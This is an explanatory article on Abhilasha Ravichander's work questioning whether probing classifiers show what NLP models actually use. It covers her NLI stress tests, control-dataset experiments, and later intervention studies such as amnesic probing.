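# Abhilasha Ravichander's critique of probing classifiers

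## Ravichander's early work and the rise of probing, 2016 to 2019

Researchers use probing classifiers to study neural networks that process language. Such a network turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its answer from that list. A probing classifier, or probe, is a separate, much smaller model that learns to predict a property of the sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, from the representation alone. From about 2016, researchers took a probe's success as evidence about how the larger network works. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) objected in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a network's representations can contain a property the network does not need for its task.

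Abhilasha Ravichander, the first of the three, is a language-technology researcher. According to her résumé, she came to Carnegie Mellon University for a master's degree in 2016 and stayed for a doctorate under Eduard Hovy and Norman Sadeh, which she finished in 2022. She then held postdoctoral posts at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, and at the University of Washington. In September 2025, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS, 2025) announced that she would join its tenure-track faculty, and she now leads a research group there, the QUEST lab. On her website, she describes her aim as "building trustworthy AI systems". The first means she lists is "understanding how pretraining and posttraining data shape downstream behavior", that is, how the text a model learns from affects what it later does. She also wants to find out why reasoning and factual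 accuracy fail, and to give people more say in how AI systems are developed.

### The task and the probe

Much of her early work concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) gives the premise "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles" and the hypothesis "The broadway production of The Lion King is no longer enthusiastically attended." Here the hypothesis follows from the premise. A hypothesis describing sold-out houses would contradict it, and one giving the price of a ticket would do neither. The pair comes from MultiNLI, a collection of about 390,000 training examples for which paid online workers wrote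 the hypotheses. Researchers adopted NLI as a test of language understanding because, in principle, doing it well requires handling negation, quantity, ambiguity and much else.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, developed a procedure that became a standard for later studies. To find out whether a network trained on NLI had picked up something about tense, they first trained a sentence encoder, the part of a network that turns a sentence into a representation, on about a million NLI pairs. NLI was the main task, the task the network itself learns. They then froze the encoder, so that its internal settings could no longer change, and ran 100,000 sentences from a corpus of books through it. They stored each representation with a label, past or present, for the tense of the main verb. They trained the probe on these stored pairs, without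 giving it the sentences themselves, and tested it on 10,000 new sentences.

Probing accuracy is the share of test sentences for which the probe predicts the correct label from the frozen encoder's output. Half of the sentences were in the past tense and half in the present, so guessing scores 50%. Conneau and colleagues also used different main-verb forms in the training and test sentences, so a probe could not succeed just by memorizing that "said" is past.

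With the best of three encoders trained on NLI, the probe reached 86.7%. Conneau and colleagues inferred from success of this kind that the encoder "is storing readable tense information" in its representations. Taken literally, this means only that tense is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the representation better than chance. It leaves open whether the model uses tense, that is, whether removing or changing the information would change the model's answers. Other researchers were less careful about this distinction. Hupkes and colleagues, who called their probes "diagnostic classifiers", took high accuracy to mean that a network was keeping track of the information in question, and Ravichander and colleagues cite a growing body of work that used probes to identify the information models rely on.

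The 2018 figures already gave reason for caution. An untrained encoder with random settings reached a probing accuracy of 89.2% on tense, compared with 86.7% for the encoder trained on NLI. Averaging the vectors for the words in the sentence gave 89.1%. (A word vector is a list of numbers for a single word, learned beforehand from large amounts of text.) Conneau and colleagues sensibly explained the average's score by noting that most verbs in a sentence share a tense, and that in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common one. Word vectors capture tense, so averaging them preserves it. But all the encoders took those same word vectors as input, so the trained encoder's score is weak evidence of what NLI training taught the network.

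Conneau and colleagues compared more than 40 sets of sentence representations to see whether probing accuracy was linked to performance on practical tasks. Which words a sentence contains was the crudest property they tested, and the only one whose probing accuracy rose with performance on every practical task. This correlation across encoders cannot show what any single encoder does with a property it stores.

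### Testing models from the outside

While probing spread, Ravichander was studying a related question, what a good benchmark score measures. By 2018 the better published sentence-encoder systems for NLI answered 70 to 74% of MultiNLI's questions correctly. Naik and Ravichander, who contributed equally to the stress-test paper, suspected that pattern matching accounted for a good part of this accuracy. They took the best single system, by Nie and Bansal, and sorted a sample of its mistakes by likely cause. They attributed 29% to word overlap, since the system tended to answer "follows" when two sentences shared many words. They attributed another 13% to strong negation words such as "no", which led the system to answer "contradicts", as in the Lion King pair. They could find no cause for 26%.

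From this list they built six large test sets automatically. Two of them, the antonymy and numerical sets, test competence. The antonymy set replaces a word with its opposite, so "I love the Cinderella story" is paired with "I hate the Cinderella story", and the correct answer is always contradiction. The numerical set takes sentences from algebra problems and changes a number or puts "more than" or "less than" before it. Three more sets add a distraction that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Joining a hypothesis to a statement that is always true doesn't affect whether it follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. So the negation set adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the word-overlap set adds "and true is true", and the length set adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The sixth set introduces a spelling mistake. Human annotators had little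 trouble with samples of the odd-looking sentences, agreeing with the intended labels 91% of the time on the word-overlap set and 85% on the length set.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the half of the data whose genres match the training set. Random guessing scores 33. The first baseline is a simple recurrent network, and the second adds up word vectors and ignores word order.

| Test | Four published systems | Recurrent baseline | Word-sum baseline |
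|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (original) | 70.3–74.2 | 70.2 | 63.5 |
| Antonymy | 11.6–36.4 | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | 21.2–30.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| Word overlap | 47.2–58.3 | 57.0 | 53.6 |
| Negation | 39.5–52.4 | 51.4 | 43.7 |
| Length mismatch | 48.2–63.7 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| Spelling errors | 51.1–68.3 | 65.0 | 60.3 |

On numerical reasoning, no system beat random guessing, and the simple recurrent baseline scored higher than all four published systems. In about 86% of the errors on antonymy, the model answered "follows", presumably because the two sentences differed by only one word. Nie and Bansal's system, which ranked first on MultiNLI, came last on four of the six stress tests. That ranking should count for less because Naik and Ravichander had designed the tests around the system's mistakes, but the general drop in performance does not depend on it.

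On the negation test, accuracy fell by about 23 points on average. If the word "not" had been misleading the models, they should have answered "contradicts" more often, but they answered "neither" more often instead. Naik and colleagues concluded that the extra words had lowered accuracy more by making the two sentences less alike than by adding a negation, which means the test had largely measured the models' reliance on similar wording.

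Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, examined whether models fail such tests because they cannot learn the skill or because their training data did not require it. They trained existing models further on a small number of stress-test examples, which Naik and Ravichander generated for them. On word overlap and negation, 100 examples were enough for one model to close over 90% of the performance gap while keeping its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The spelling and length tests stayed hard. On the numerical set the gap closed completely, but accuracy on the original data fell because three simple rules are enough to score above 80% on the numerical set. For example, 95% of the hypotheses that contain "more than" or "less than" have the answer "neither".

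So at least two of the tests exposed gaps in MultiNLI more than a limit of the models, and the numerical one covered less of arithmetic than its name suggested. But when Naik and Ravichander tried a similar fix themselves, it had only a narrow effect. After they added "and false is not true" to a copy of every training example, the recurrent baseline recovered to 68.9% on the negation test. When they swapped the phrase for "and green is not red", it fell back to 49.0%. The model had learned to ignore one phrase rather than irrelevant truths in general. Later studies using the design have guarded against this. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), for example, draws at random from six such phrases.

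In *EQUATE*, Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) returned to numbers with broader materials, using five NLI test sets. Three come from real text (news articles, economics headlines on Reddit, and older NLI collections), and two are synthetic, including the numerical stress test. In one item from the other synthetic set, the premise is that each of farmer Cunningham's 6,048 lambs is black or white and that 193 are white. The hypothesis that 5,855 are black follows by subtraction.

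Ravichander and colleagues compared nine published models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in each test set. Averaged over the five sets, five of the models did worse than the baseline. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, beat it by 1.7 points, and OpenAI's first GPT beat it by 5.8. GPT scored 50.0% on problems like the one about the lambs, the same as the baseline. Ravichander and colleagues also wrote a program, Q-REAS, that extracts the quantities from both sentences and searches for an equation to connect them. It beat the baseline by 10.6 points on average, although nearly all of the gain came from the synthetic sets. Neither Q-REAS nor any of the nine models beat the baseline on Reddit headlines.

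GPT did much better on news. To test whether it was handling numbers in natural prose, Ravichander and colleagues changed the number in hypotheses that had followed from their premises, so that a crash with 79 dead in the premise had 80 dead in the hypothesis. GPT's accuracy dropped from 72.04% to 51.18% because it had mostly been relying on the words, while Q-REAS's rose from 75.36% to 98.1%. This is perhaps the most telling result in these two papers, because the test changes only the number and shows how the answers change.

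In the same year, *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (Ravichander, Black and colleagues, 2019) introduced PrivacyQA, a set of 1,750 questions about the privacy policies of 35 mobile apps. Members of the public wrote the questions without seeing the policies, and seven experts with legal training marked the sentences that answered them. Systems received a single score combining the share of correct sentences they found with the share of their chosen sentences that were correct. The best BERT system scored 39.8, compared with 28.0 for a system that labeled every question unanswerable and 68.9 for the experts when measured against one another.

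### Why probing appealed

Building these tests took a great deal of labour. For the news portion of EQUATE alone, five crowdworkers judged each pair, and experts then settled the disagreements and removed pairs that did not depend on a quantity. Even so, the results were less certain than one would like, as the negation test and the three-rule shortcut had shown. Ravichander and colleagues later called such challenge sets "challenging and expensive" to build, and noted how hard it is to isolate a single phenomenon in them. Picking out ordinary test items that involve a phenomenon and reporting accuracy on those takes less work, but is worse. The simple baselines averaged 67% on the MultiNLI items that annotators had marked for antonymy, but scored only 13.2% and 6.3% on the antonymy stress test.

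Probes seemed to avoid most of these problems. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Yossi Adi, Yonatan Belinkov and three colleagues argued that existing ways of inspecting a network's hidden units depended on the particular model, whereas a small prediction task works on any sentence representation. (Belinkov would join Ravichander's critique four years later.) Conneau and colleagues added that a simple question, such as whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, leaves less room for hidden biases than a complex task like NLI. An automatic parser could label hundreds of thousands of sentences, which could then be reused for every new encoder. Most importantly, a probe uses the same numbers from which the network computes its answer, whereas researchers using a challenge set see only whether answers are right or wrong and have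 to guess at the cause.

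## What a successful probe does not show: the experiments of 2020 and 2021

A researcher can't tell whether a model needs the information about tense that a probe finds in it without knowing what the main task requires, and nobody knows exactly what NLI requires. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy avoided this problem by changing the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, a May 2020 preprint published at the computational linguistics conference EACL in April 2021, they trained models on data in which a property could not help with the task and checked whether a probe could still find it in the models.

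### Control datasets

Ravichander and colleagues call such training data a control dataset. To make one for tense, they ran a parser over MultiNLI and kept only the pairs in which both sentences have a main verb in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. Because every sentence is in the past tense, knowing a sentence's tense does not help in deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. They built two more control datasets the same way, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular direct objects (43,178 pairs).

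A smaller training set could by itself change what a model learns, so for each control dataset Ravichander and her colleagues also trained the same models on a sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs of the same size, in which the property varies. They then probed all the models with the standard sentences from Conneau and colleagues.

Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) compares this design with an earlier one by Hewitt and Liang, who gave the probe random labels to see how much it could memorize. Their test was of the probe itself, whereas a control dataset tests whether the main task is responsible for what the probe finds.

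One of the models was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions and here averages the vectors it computes at each word. The probe predicted tense with 82.93% accuracy when the BiLSTM had trained on ordinary pairs and 82.79% when it had trained only on past-tense pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Ravichander and colleagues tested four encoders on three properties, and the largest gap between ordinary and control models in the twelve comparisons was 2.6 points. Probes scored slightly lower on the control models in ten of the twelve, so varied data may add a little, but the encoders captured most of the information without it. The control models had also learned their main task. On NLI pairs entirely in the past tense, this BiLSTM answered 65.08% correctly after control training and 63.53% after ordinary training.

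Ravichander and colleagues describe a property as incidentally encoded when a probe can decode it from the representation even though the main task does not need it.

### Where the information comes from

If NLI training did not put tense into the representations, the most likely source was the word vectors. The models started from a pretrained set called GloVe, so probing an "NLI model" meant probing the result of both GloVe's pretraining and NLI training. To separate the two, Ravichander and colleagues started the models from random word vectors and let NLI training adjust them. With the full MultiNLI data, the averaging BiLSTM's tense score fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Its NLI accuracy fell much less, from 70.05% to 63.33%.

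They then repeated the control experiment with random word vectors, and again the control made almost no difference. The table gives probing accuracy in percent for the averaging BiLSTM.

| Word vectors at the start | NLI training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | All of MultiNLI | 82.48 | 76.53 | 72.29 |
| Pretrained | Ordinary sample | 82.93 | 79.53 | 76.11 |
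| Pretrained | Control dataset | 82.79 | 78.81 | 75.48 |
| Random | All of MultiNLI | 61.40 | 67.68 | 63.87 |
| Random | Ordinary sample | 63.75 | 68.50 | 63.89 |
| Random | Control dataset | 63.07 | 69.12 | 63.77 |

The first two rows show that, with pretrained vectors, the model trained on all 392,702 pairs has lower probing accuracy than the one trained on a much smaller sample. Ravichander and colleagues do not discuss this drop, which occurs for all three recurrent encoders on all three properties and is nearly ten points for one encoder on subject number. If NLI training were teaching these models tense and number, more of it should have raised the scores.

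The probe beats chance by at least 11 points even with random word vectors, and Ravichander and colleagues leave the cause to future work. This may be because different words still have different vectors, so a probe could learn that sentences containing "was" are usually in the past tense.

A study of image networks from the following month suggests that much of this information is present before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures in which shape, texture and color varied independently, and trained networks to recognize one of the three. Before any training, a linear classifier could read color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a standard image network. In a second set of pictures, which showed large letters made up of small ones, it identified both the large and the small letter over 60% of the time, where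 chance was 4.3%. Training a network on one feature made the features irrelevant to its task harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance.

### A property that is pure noise

Tense in the English sentences might have been useful after all, so Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial version of NLI in which they controlled everything. The premise and the hypothesis are strings of up to 30 letters that begin with *a* or *b*, and the hypothesis "follows" if it begins with the same letter as the premise. So *ba* follows from *b*, but *ab* does not. They then inserted the letter *c*, which has no connection with the right answer, after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings.

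They trained a BiLSTM on 20,000 such pairs, and it reached 100% accuracy on the main task when tested on new pairs. A probe trained on its representations predicted whether a string contained a *c* with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer.

In three other versions, the *c* was related to something in the data. In one, it appeared in every string beginning with *a*, which made it a partial clue to the answer. The probe scored 91.08%, hardly more than when the *c* was noise, so a researcher who saw only a score of about 90% could not have told a partial clue from noise. In another, the *c* appeared only in pairs where the hypothesis followed, which gave the answer away completely, and the probe scored 100%.

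Ravichander and colleagues also varied the size of the representation from 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on the main task stayed the same, but the probe did worse on the smaller representations, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains more information that the main task does not require. Making the probe larger did not reliably raise its accuracy, and even the smallest probes scored well above chance.

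This experiment also fills a gap left by the tense experiment. A control dataset shows that a model did not need tense during training, which is slightly different from showing that tense has no effect on its answers. A model trained only on past-tense sentences might still answer differently when given one in the present tense. In the noise version, the model got every test pair right whether or not the strings contained a *c*, so the *c* was not changing its answers.

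### How far the argument goes

Ravichander and colleagues attack the inference from "a probe can decode this property" to "the model uses it". The letter *c* refutes that inference as a general rule, because probes could decode it although the model did not use it. But the experiments do not show that probes never find information a model uses, or even that they seldom do. In a footnote, Ravichander and colleagues call their study evidence that probing performance "does not correlate to task importance", which is too strong. To measure a correlation, they would have needed a range of properties of known and differing importance, and they had this only in the synthetic task. In that task, the score reached its maximum when the *c* revealed the answer. Belinkov himself cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models relied more on properties that were easier to extract.

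The NLI experiments also have weaknesses. Ravichander and colleagues say they are comparing models that need tense with models that do not, but they never establish that ordinary NLI needs it. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), which introduced MultiNLI, lists tense among the things a model must handle. Yet in its own data, matching tense is almost useless as a clue. It occurs in 69% of pairs, and the most common answer for those pairs is right 37% of the time, compared with about 35% for all pairs. If ordinary NLI hardly needs tense either, the two sets of models had a similar need for it, and their similar scores are unsurprising. The control models still count as evidence against the inference, because they scored around 80% when they had no use for tense.

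The controls were probably imperfect as well. When Ravichander and colleagues applied their automatic labels to the standard probing sentences, the labels matched the existing ones 89.37% of the time on tense and about 88% on subject and object number. They draw no conclusion from this. But if the labels were wrong equally often in MultiNLI, about a fifth of the "past-tense" pairs would contain at least one sentence that was not in the past tense, so the training data would still vary somewhat in tense. Even with perfect labels, verbs outside the main clause could vary in tense. The synthetic task has neither problem, which is a good reason to base the argument on it.

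The largest omission is the transformer, the architecture behind BERT and most language models since, which Ravichander and colleagues left to future work. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how transformers can also learn features that seem useless for their task. A transformer trained to predict the next word uses the same parameters to compute a representation at every position in a text. A feature that does not help with the next word can therefore arise in two ways. In "pre-caching", the model stores the feature because later positions will use it. In "circuit sharing", the feature helps at some other position, and the shared parameters compute it everywhere. When Rofin and colleagues blocked these two routes in small transformers, probes became much worse at finding these features. In a transformer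 trained on the board game Othello, circuit sharing contributed most to the representation of squares with no bearing on the next legal move. Only circuit sharing resembles incidental encoding as Ravichander means it, since pre-cached information helps with later predictions.

Ravichander and colleagues did not reject probes. Knowing what a model's representations contain is useful to someone who plans to reuse them for another purpose, however the information got there. They also point out that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If a model keeps its accuracy after researchers have suppressed a property, it did not need that property, whereas a drop in accuracy can have other causes. A failed probe can also be informative, because a model cannot use information that its representations lack, but a different classifier might have found the information.

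### Does BERT know that a robin is a bird?

Later in 2020, Ravichander also questioned whether the knowledge a test finds in a model is general or depends on how the question is phrased. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) examined hypernymy, the relation between a word and a broader category, such as "robin" and "bird". An earlier study by Allyson Ettinger had found BERT "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms". Her evidence was a cloze test of only 18 items, which used fill-in-the-blank queries such as "A robin is a ___" and required no trained classifier.

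Ravichander and colleagues extended Ettinger's 18-item test to 576 nouns and nine categories, including birds, tools and vegetables, and took the category to which BERT gave the highest probability as its answer. They also put each query in the plural ("Robins are ___"), since a system that has learned what a robin is should complete both forms correctly. On Ettinger's items, BERT scored 100% in the singular and 77.78% in the plural. On the larger set, it scored 67.53% and 44.10%, and it got both forms right for only 36.63% of the nouns. Its errors included "cars are trees". Picking the category whose word2vec vector (an older kind of word vector) was closest to the noun's gave the right answer in both forms for 43.75% of the nouns. In the plural, the sentence frame hardly helped BERT, which scored 39.76% when given only the noun followed by a blank.

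The same study trained a probe on BERT's representations of two words, each in a sentence from Wikipedia, to decide whether one was a hypernym of the other, meaning a word for its category. The nouns in the test were always new to the probe. It scored 92.81% when their categories had appeared in its training data, but only 58.48% when the categories were new too. Chance on that harder test was 50%, and older word vectors gave 58.15%. The probe had apparently learned to recognize birds or tools in BERT's representations without learning the general relation between a word and its category. However, the data had only nine categories, which gave the probe few examples of that relation, so some of the failure may be due to the probe rather than to BERT's representations.

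Ravichander and colleagues suspected that BERT was repeating sentences it had seen. When Wikipedia contained a pair in the form "X is a Y", BERT answered correctly 78.34% of the time, well above its average. This fits their suspicion, but pairs written in that form may also be more familiar in other ways. The nouns BERT got right were more frequent on Wikipedia in general.

Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, replied that simple queries may understate BERT's ability to identify a word's category. They tested 863 words, and BERT had to choose each word's category from its whole vocabulary. "A robin is a ___" produced the right category 30.3% of the time, while "a ___, such as a robin" did so 48.3% of the time. Naming a second member of the category raised the score to 51.7%, or 57.4% if they ignored answers that repeated the word. They also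 warned that BERT splits many plural nouns into several pieces, so those nouns cannot fill a single blank. This was probably a smaller problem for Ravichander and colleagues, who used nine common categories, but it may have lowered BERT's score somewhat.

So a low cloze score is weak evidence that BERT lacks a piece of knowledge. But the criticism that BERT is inconsistent still holds, because a system with a general grasp of categories should not depend so heavily on the wording. Hanna and Mareček accept this. For city names, BERT often completed the "such as" query with "few", as in "a few, such as Minneapolis". They conclude that their method cannot distinguish understanding from memorization.

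Newer models do only somewhat better. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell six relations between words apart, with no word appearing in both the training and test data. They scored the probes on a scale up to 1, after subtracting what a probe achieves on random vectors. For hypernymy, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.25, ModernBERT 0.23 and LLaDA 0.19, compared with 0.12 for older word vectors. The probes were poor at recognizing that the relation reverses when the two words swap places, with a best score of 0.18. They also did worse when a word was more steps away from its category ("robin" is one step from "bird" and two from "animal"). These probes can find only fairly simple patterns, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about how well the models handle categories in practice.

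That caution seems right, because information that a probe finds in a recent model can still have little influence on the model's answers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between a thing and its parent category were decodable in all four models tested. In two Llama models, the directions that carried this information also had a fair amount of influence on the word the model predicted, but in Qwen3 14B they often had little.

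## Testing whether models use what probes find, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can test directly whether a model uses a property through an intervention, which changes or removes information about that property in the model's representations. Ravichander and colleagues tried one in the appendix to their 2020 paper, on the artificial task with the random letter *c*.

### Removing a property

They trained the encoder together with an adversary, a second classifier that learned to predict from the representation whether a string contained a *c*. Each training step adjusted the adversary to improve its predictions and the encoder to make them worse, while the encoder still had to support the main task. If information about the *c* disappeared from the representation and the model kept its accuracy, the model did not need that information for the task.

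Ravichander and colleagues tried six strengths of this pressure. The model's accuracy never fell below 99.98%, and the adversary did no better than guessing. But a fresh classifier trained on the finished representations predicted the *c* with 94.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with 90.3% without an adversary. The information was still in the representations, in a form the adversary could not detect.

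A drop in accuracy would not have shown that the model used the property either. An encoder trained to remove tense, for example, might also lose some information about which verb a sentence contains, which is needed for NLI. Training the encoder to remove a property may also make the main task too hard to learn.

Adversarial training also has the drawback of changing the encoder, so the results describe a new model rather than the one the researchers wanted to understand. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, left BERT as it was and edited its representations instead. They trained a linear probe, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The probe's weights identify directions that carry the property. They erased those directions, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe scored within a point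 of always giving the most common label. Then they passed the edited representation to the part of BERT that predicts words.

A probe could tell whether a word ended a phrase with 83.09% accuracy, compared with 58.51% for always guessing the most common label. When Elazar and colleagues removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.00% to 94.32%. These scores are high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. For coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the probe scored 92.34%, and removal cut word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.65%, so most of the drop came from losing those particular directions. Elazar and colleagues present the phrase result as agreeing with Ravichander's, and it extends her point to a transformer.

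Some of their other results are weaker. When they hid the word from BERT, as its training does, removing phrase endings lowered word-prediction accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may make slight use of them after all. They also conclude that BERT uses the grammatical relations between words. But removing those relations erased 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7.05%, compared with 12.31% for random directions. With the word hidden, the two figures were identical, which by their own rule is no evidence of use. They also found almost no correlation between a property's probing accuracy and its importance to BERT, but with only six properties they could hardly have detected one.

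Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object more generally that a probe's directions may carry more than the property it was trained to detect. In MultiNLI, negation words such as "never" often occur in examples whose answer is "contradicts", so a probe trained to detect negation will tend to rely partly on other features that signal a contradiction. Kumar and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that this can happen even when the negation features alone would give perfect accuracy, because the training method they analyze maximizes the gap between the two groups of examples and the correlated features can widen that gap. Erasing the probe's directions then removes information that the main task needs.

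To test amnesic probing, Kumar and colleagues needed a classifier that did not use negation. They built one with Ravichander's control-dataset method, training only on examples with the same value of the property. Removing negation should not have affected this classifier's accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to the level of random guessing unless negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data used for the removal. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used negation. A control dataset does not guarantee that a classifier ignores the property, but Kumar and colleagues saw the same drop with artificial sentences, where they could change the property in the text and measure the classifier's response directly.

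This is a serious problem for claims that a model uses a property when the evidence is that removing the property lowered accuracy. It matters much less for the phrase-ending result, where accuracy did not fall. Elazar and colleagues also partly guarded against it. After removing parts of speech, they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained the word-prediction step, and accuracy recovered to 97.26%. If the removal had destroyed much else that BERT needed, restoring the labels alone should not have brought accuracy back. They acknowledge, though, that the removal may still have erased some unrelated information.

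Belinkov reviewed this debate in his 2021 survey. In his view, the main limitation of probing is that researchers train the model and the probe separately, and no longer consider the model's own task by the time they have a probing score. He treats the control datasets he had helped to design as one check among several, and says they cast doubt on causal claims, but he does not conclude that probes miss what models use. He discusses amnesic probing alongside a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's representations. The adjustments had little effect on word prediction in general but improved it on sentences designed to test agreement between subject and verb. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features a model uses, which is compatible with the conclusion of Elazar and colleagues that they do not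 always do so. Belinkov advises researchers to match the method to the question, and to intervene when the question is whether a model uses a feature.

### Probing as a measure of content

Others thought the question of use was beside the point. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property *T* and a representation *R*:

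I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's average error, measured in the same units, can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that error from H(T) gives a minimum for the mutual information. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. The estimate doesn't show whether the model uses the information, and Ravichander and colleagues describe their own inquiry as "orthogonal" to this work.

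This definition explains the case of the letter *c*. If a network gives every string a different representation, each representation contains everything about its string, including whether it has a *c*. By the same reasoning, Pimentel and colleagues prove, on the mild assumption that no two representations are exactly alike, that BERT's representations contain as much information about a property as the original sentence does. We would therefore learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. They accept this and suggest that probing may not be well grounded at all.

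Their experiments compared BERT with a control that encoded each word's identity but not the rest of the sentence. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. The word's identity supplies most of what a probe needs for that task, much as pretrained word vectors had supplied most of the tense information in Ravichander's NLI models.

Later in 2020, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues agreed in *Pareto Probing* that a probe's accuracy alone reveals only what is in the sentence. They therefore proposed judging representations by how accurate a probe can be at each level of complexity. This measures how easily a probe can extract a property, which does vary between models. That can be useful to know; Belinkov mentions, for example, that probing can help in choosing a translation model for a particular language. But the information-theoretic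 defense protects probing from Ravichander's critique only by giving up the claim she attacked, that a probe shows how a model does its task.

### Syntax in 32 models

A probe may find a property in places where the model does not use it, even if the model uses that property elsewhere. Probes can decode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from the representation of any word in it. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, intervened on these representations and found that BERT uses the information only in the subject and the words that agree with it. Existing probing measures could not distinguish those words from the rest.

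In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probing accuracy at least predicts which models are good at grammar. Conneau and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2018, but their practical tasks depended on much besides the probed property, so Agarwal and colleagues matched probes and tasks more closely. On 32 openly available transformers with up to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes to recover a sentence's grammatical tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Their main probe learns to transform the representations so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree. Its score is the share of the tree's links it recovers.

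They tested the models' behavior with BLiMP, a collection of 67 test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Across the 32 models, the main probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The other two syntax probes did no better. When Agarwal and colleagues looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant correlation for only one, the agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. They distrust even that result because a control probe's score correlated strongly with the models' accuracy on one BLiMP test, about irregular word forms. They had trained the control to recover how similar two words are in meaning, using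 only pairs with the same part of speech so that it would not pick up grammar. A correlation on a single test is therefore weak evidence that the models rely on the probed information.

They also compared results sentence by sentence on four of the hardest test sets, checking whether the probe recovered the link that should matter, such as the one between subject and verb in a test of subject-verb agreement. The probe's success or failure on that link matched the model's success or failure on the sentence pair only 40 to 60% of the time, close to what a coin toss would give.

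Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on any model, so they cannot show that the models do not use the trees. A correlation across 32 models can also be hard to find if most of the models have similar BLiMP scores, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the scores varied too little for one of the probes. But the study does undermine using probing accuracy to rank how well models handle grammar. They recommend testing behavior directly, as Ravichander was doing before probes seemed to offer a less laborious method.

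### Directions that change a model's answers

The April 2026 study *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses the same directions to measure both decodability and influence. It concerns facts such as "Tokyo is part of Japan". For each kind of fact, the researchers used a linear formula to approximate how the model gets from its representation of "Tokyo" to its representation of "Japan". They then derived a direction for each parent category, such as "part of Japan", from the formula.

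They scored decoding by how often the best-matching direction was the one for the correct parent. To score influence, they edited representations, for example by subtracting the direction for France from the representation of "Paris" and adding the one for Germany. That edit succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table gives the success rates for decoding and then editing.

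| Model | Locations | Organizations | Persons | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.12 |

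For organisms, Qwen3 14B has a higher decoding score than Llama 3.1 8B, but edits to it succeed less than a quarter as often. The researchers kept only facts that all four models had answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. Qwen3 14B may use a version of the information that these directions miss, perhaps one that no linear formula captures.

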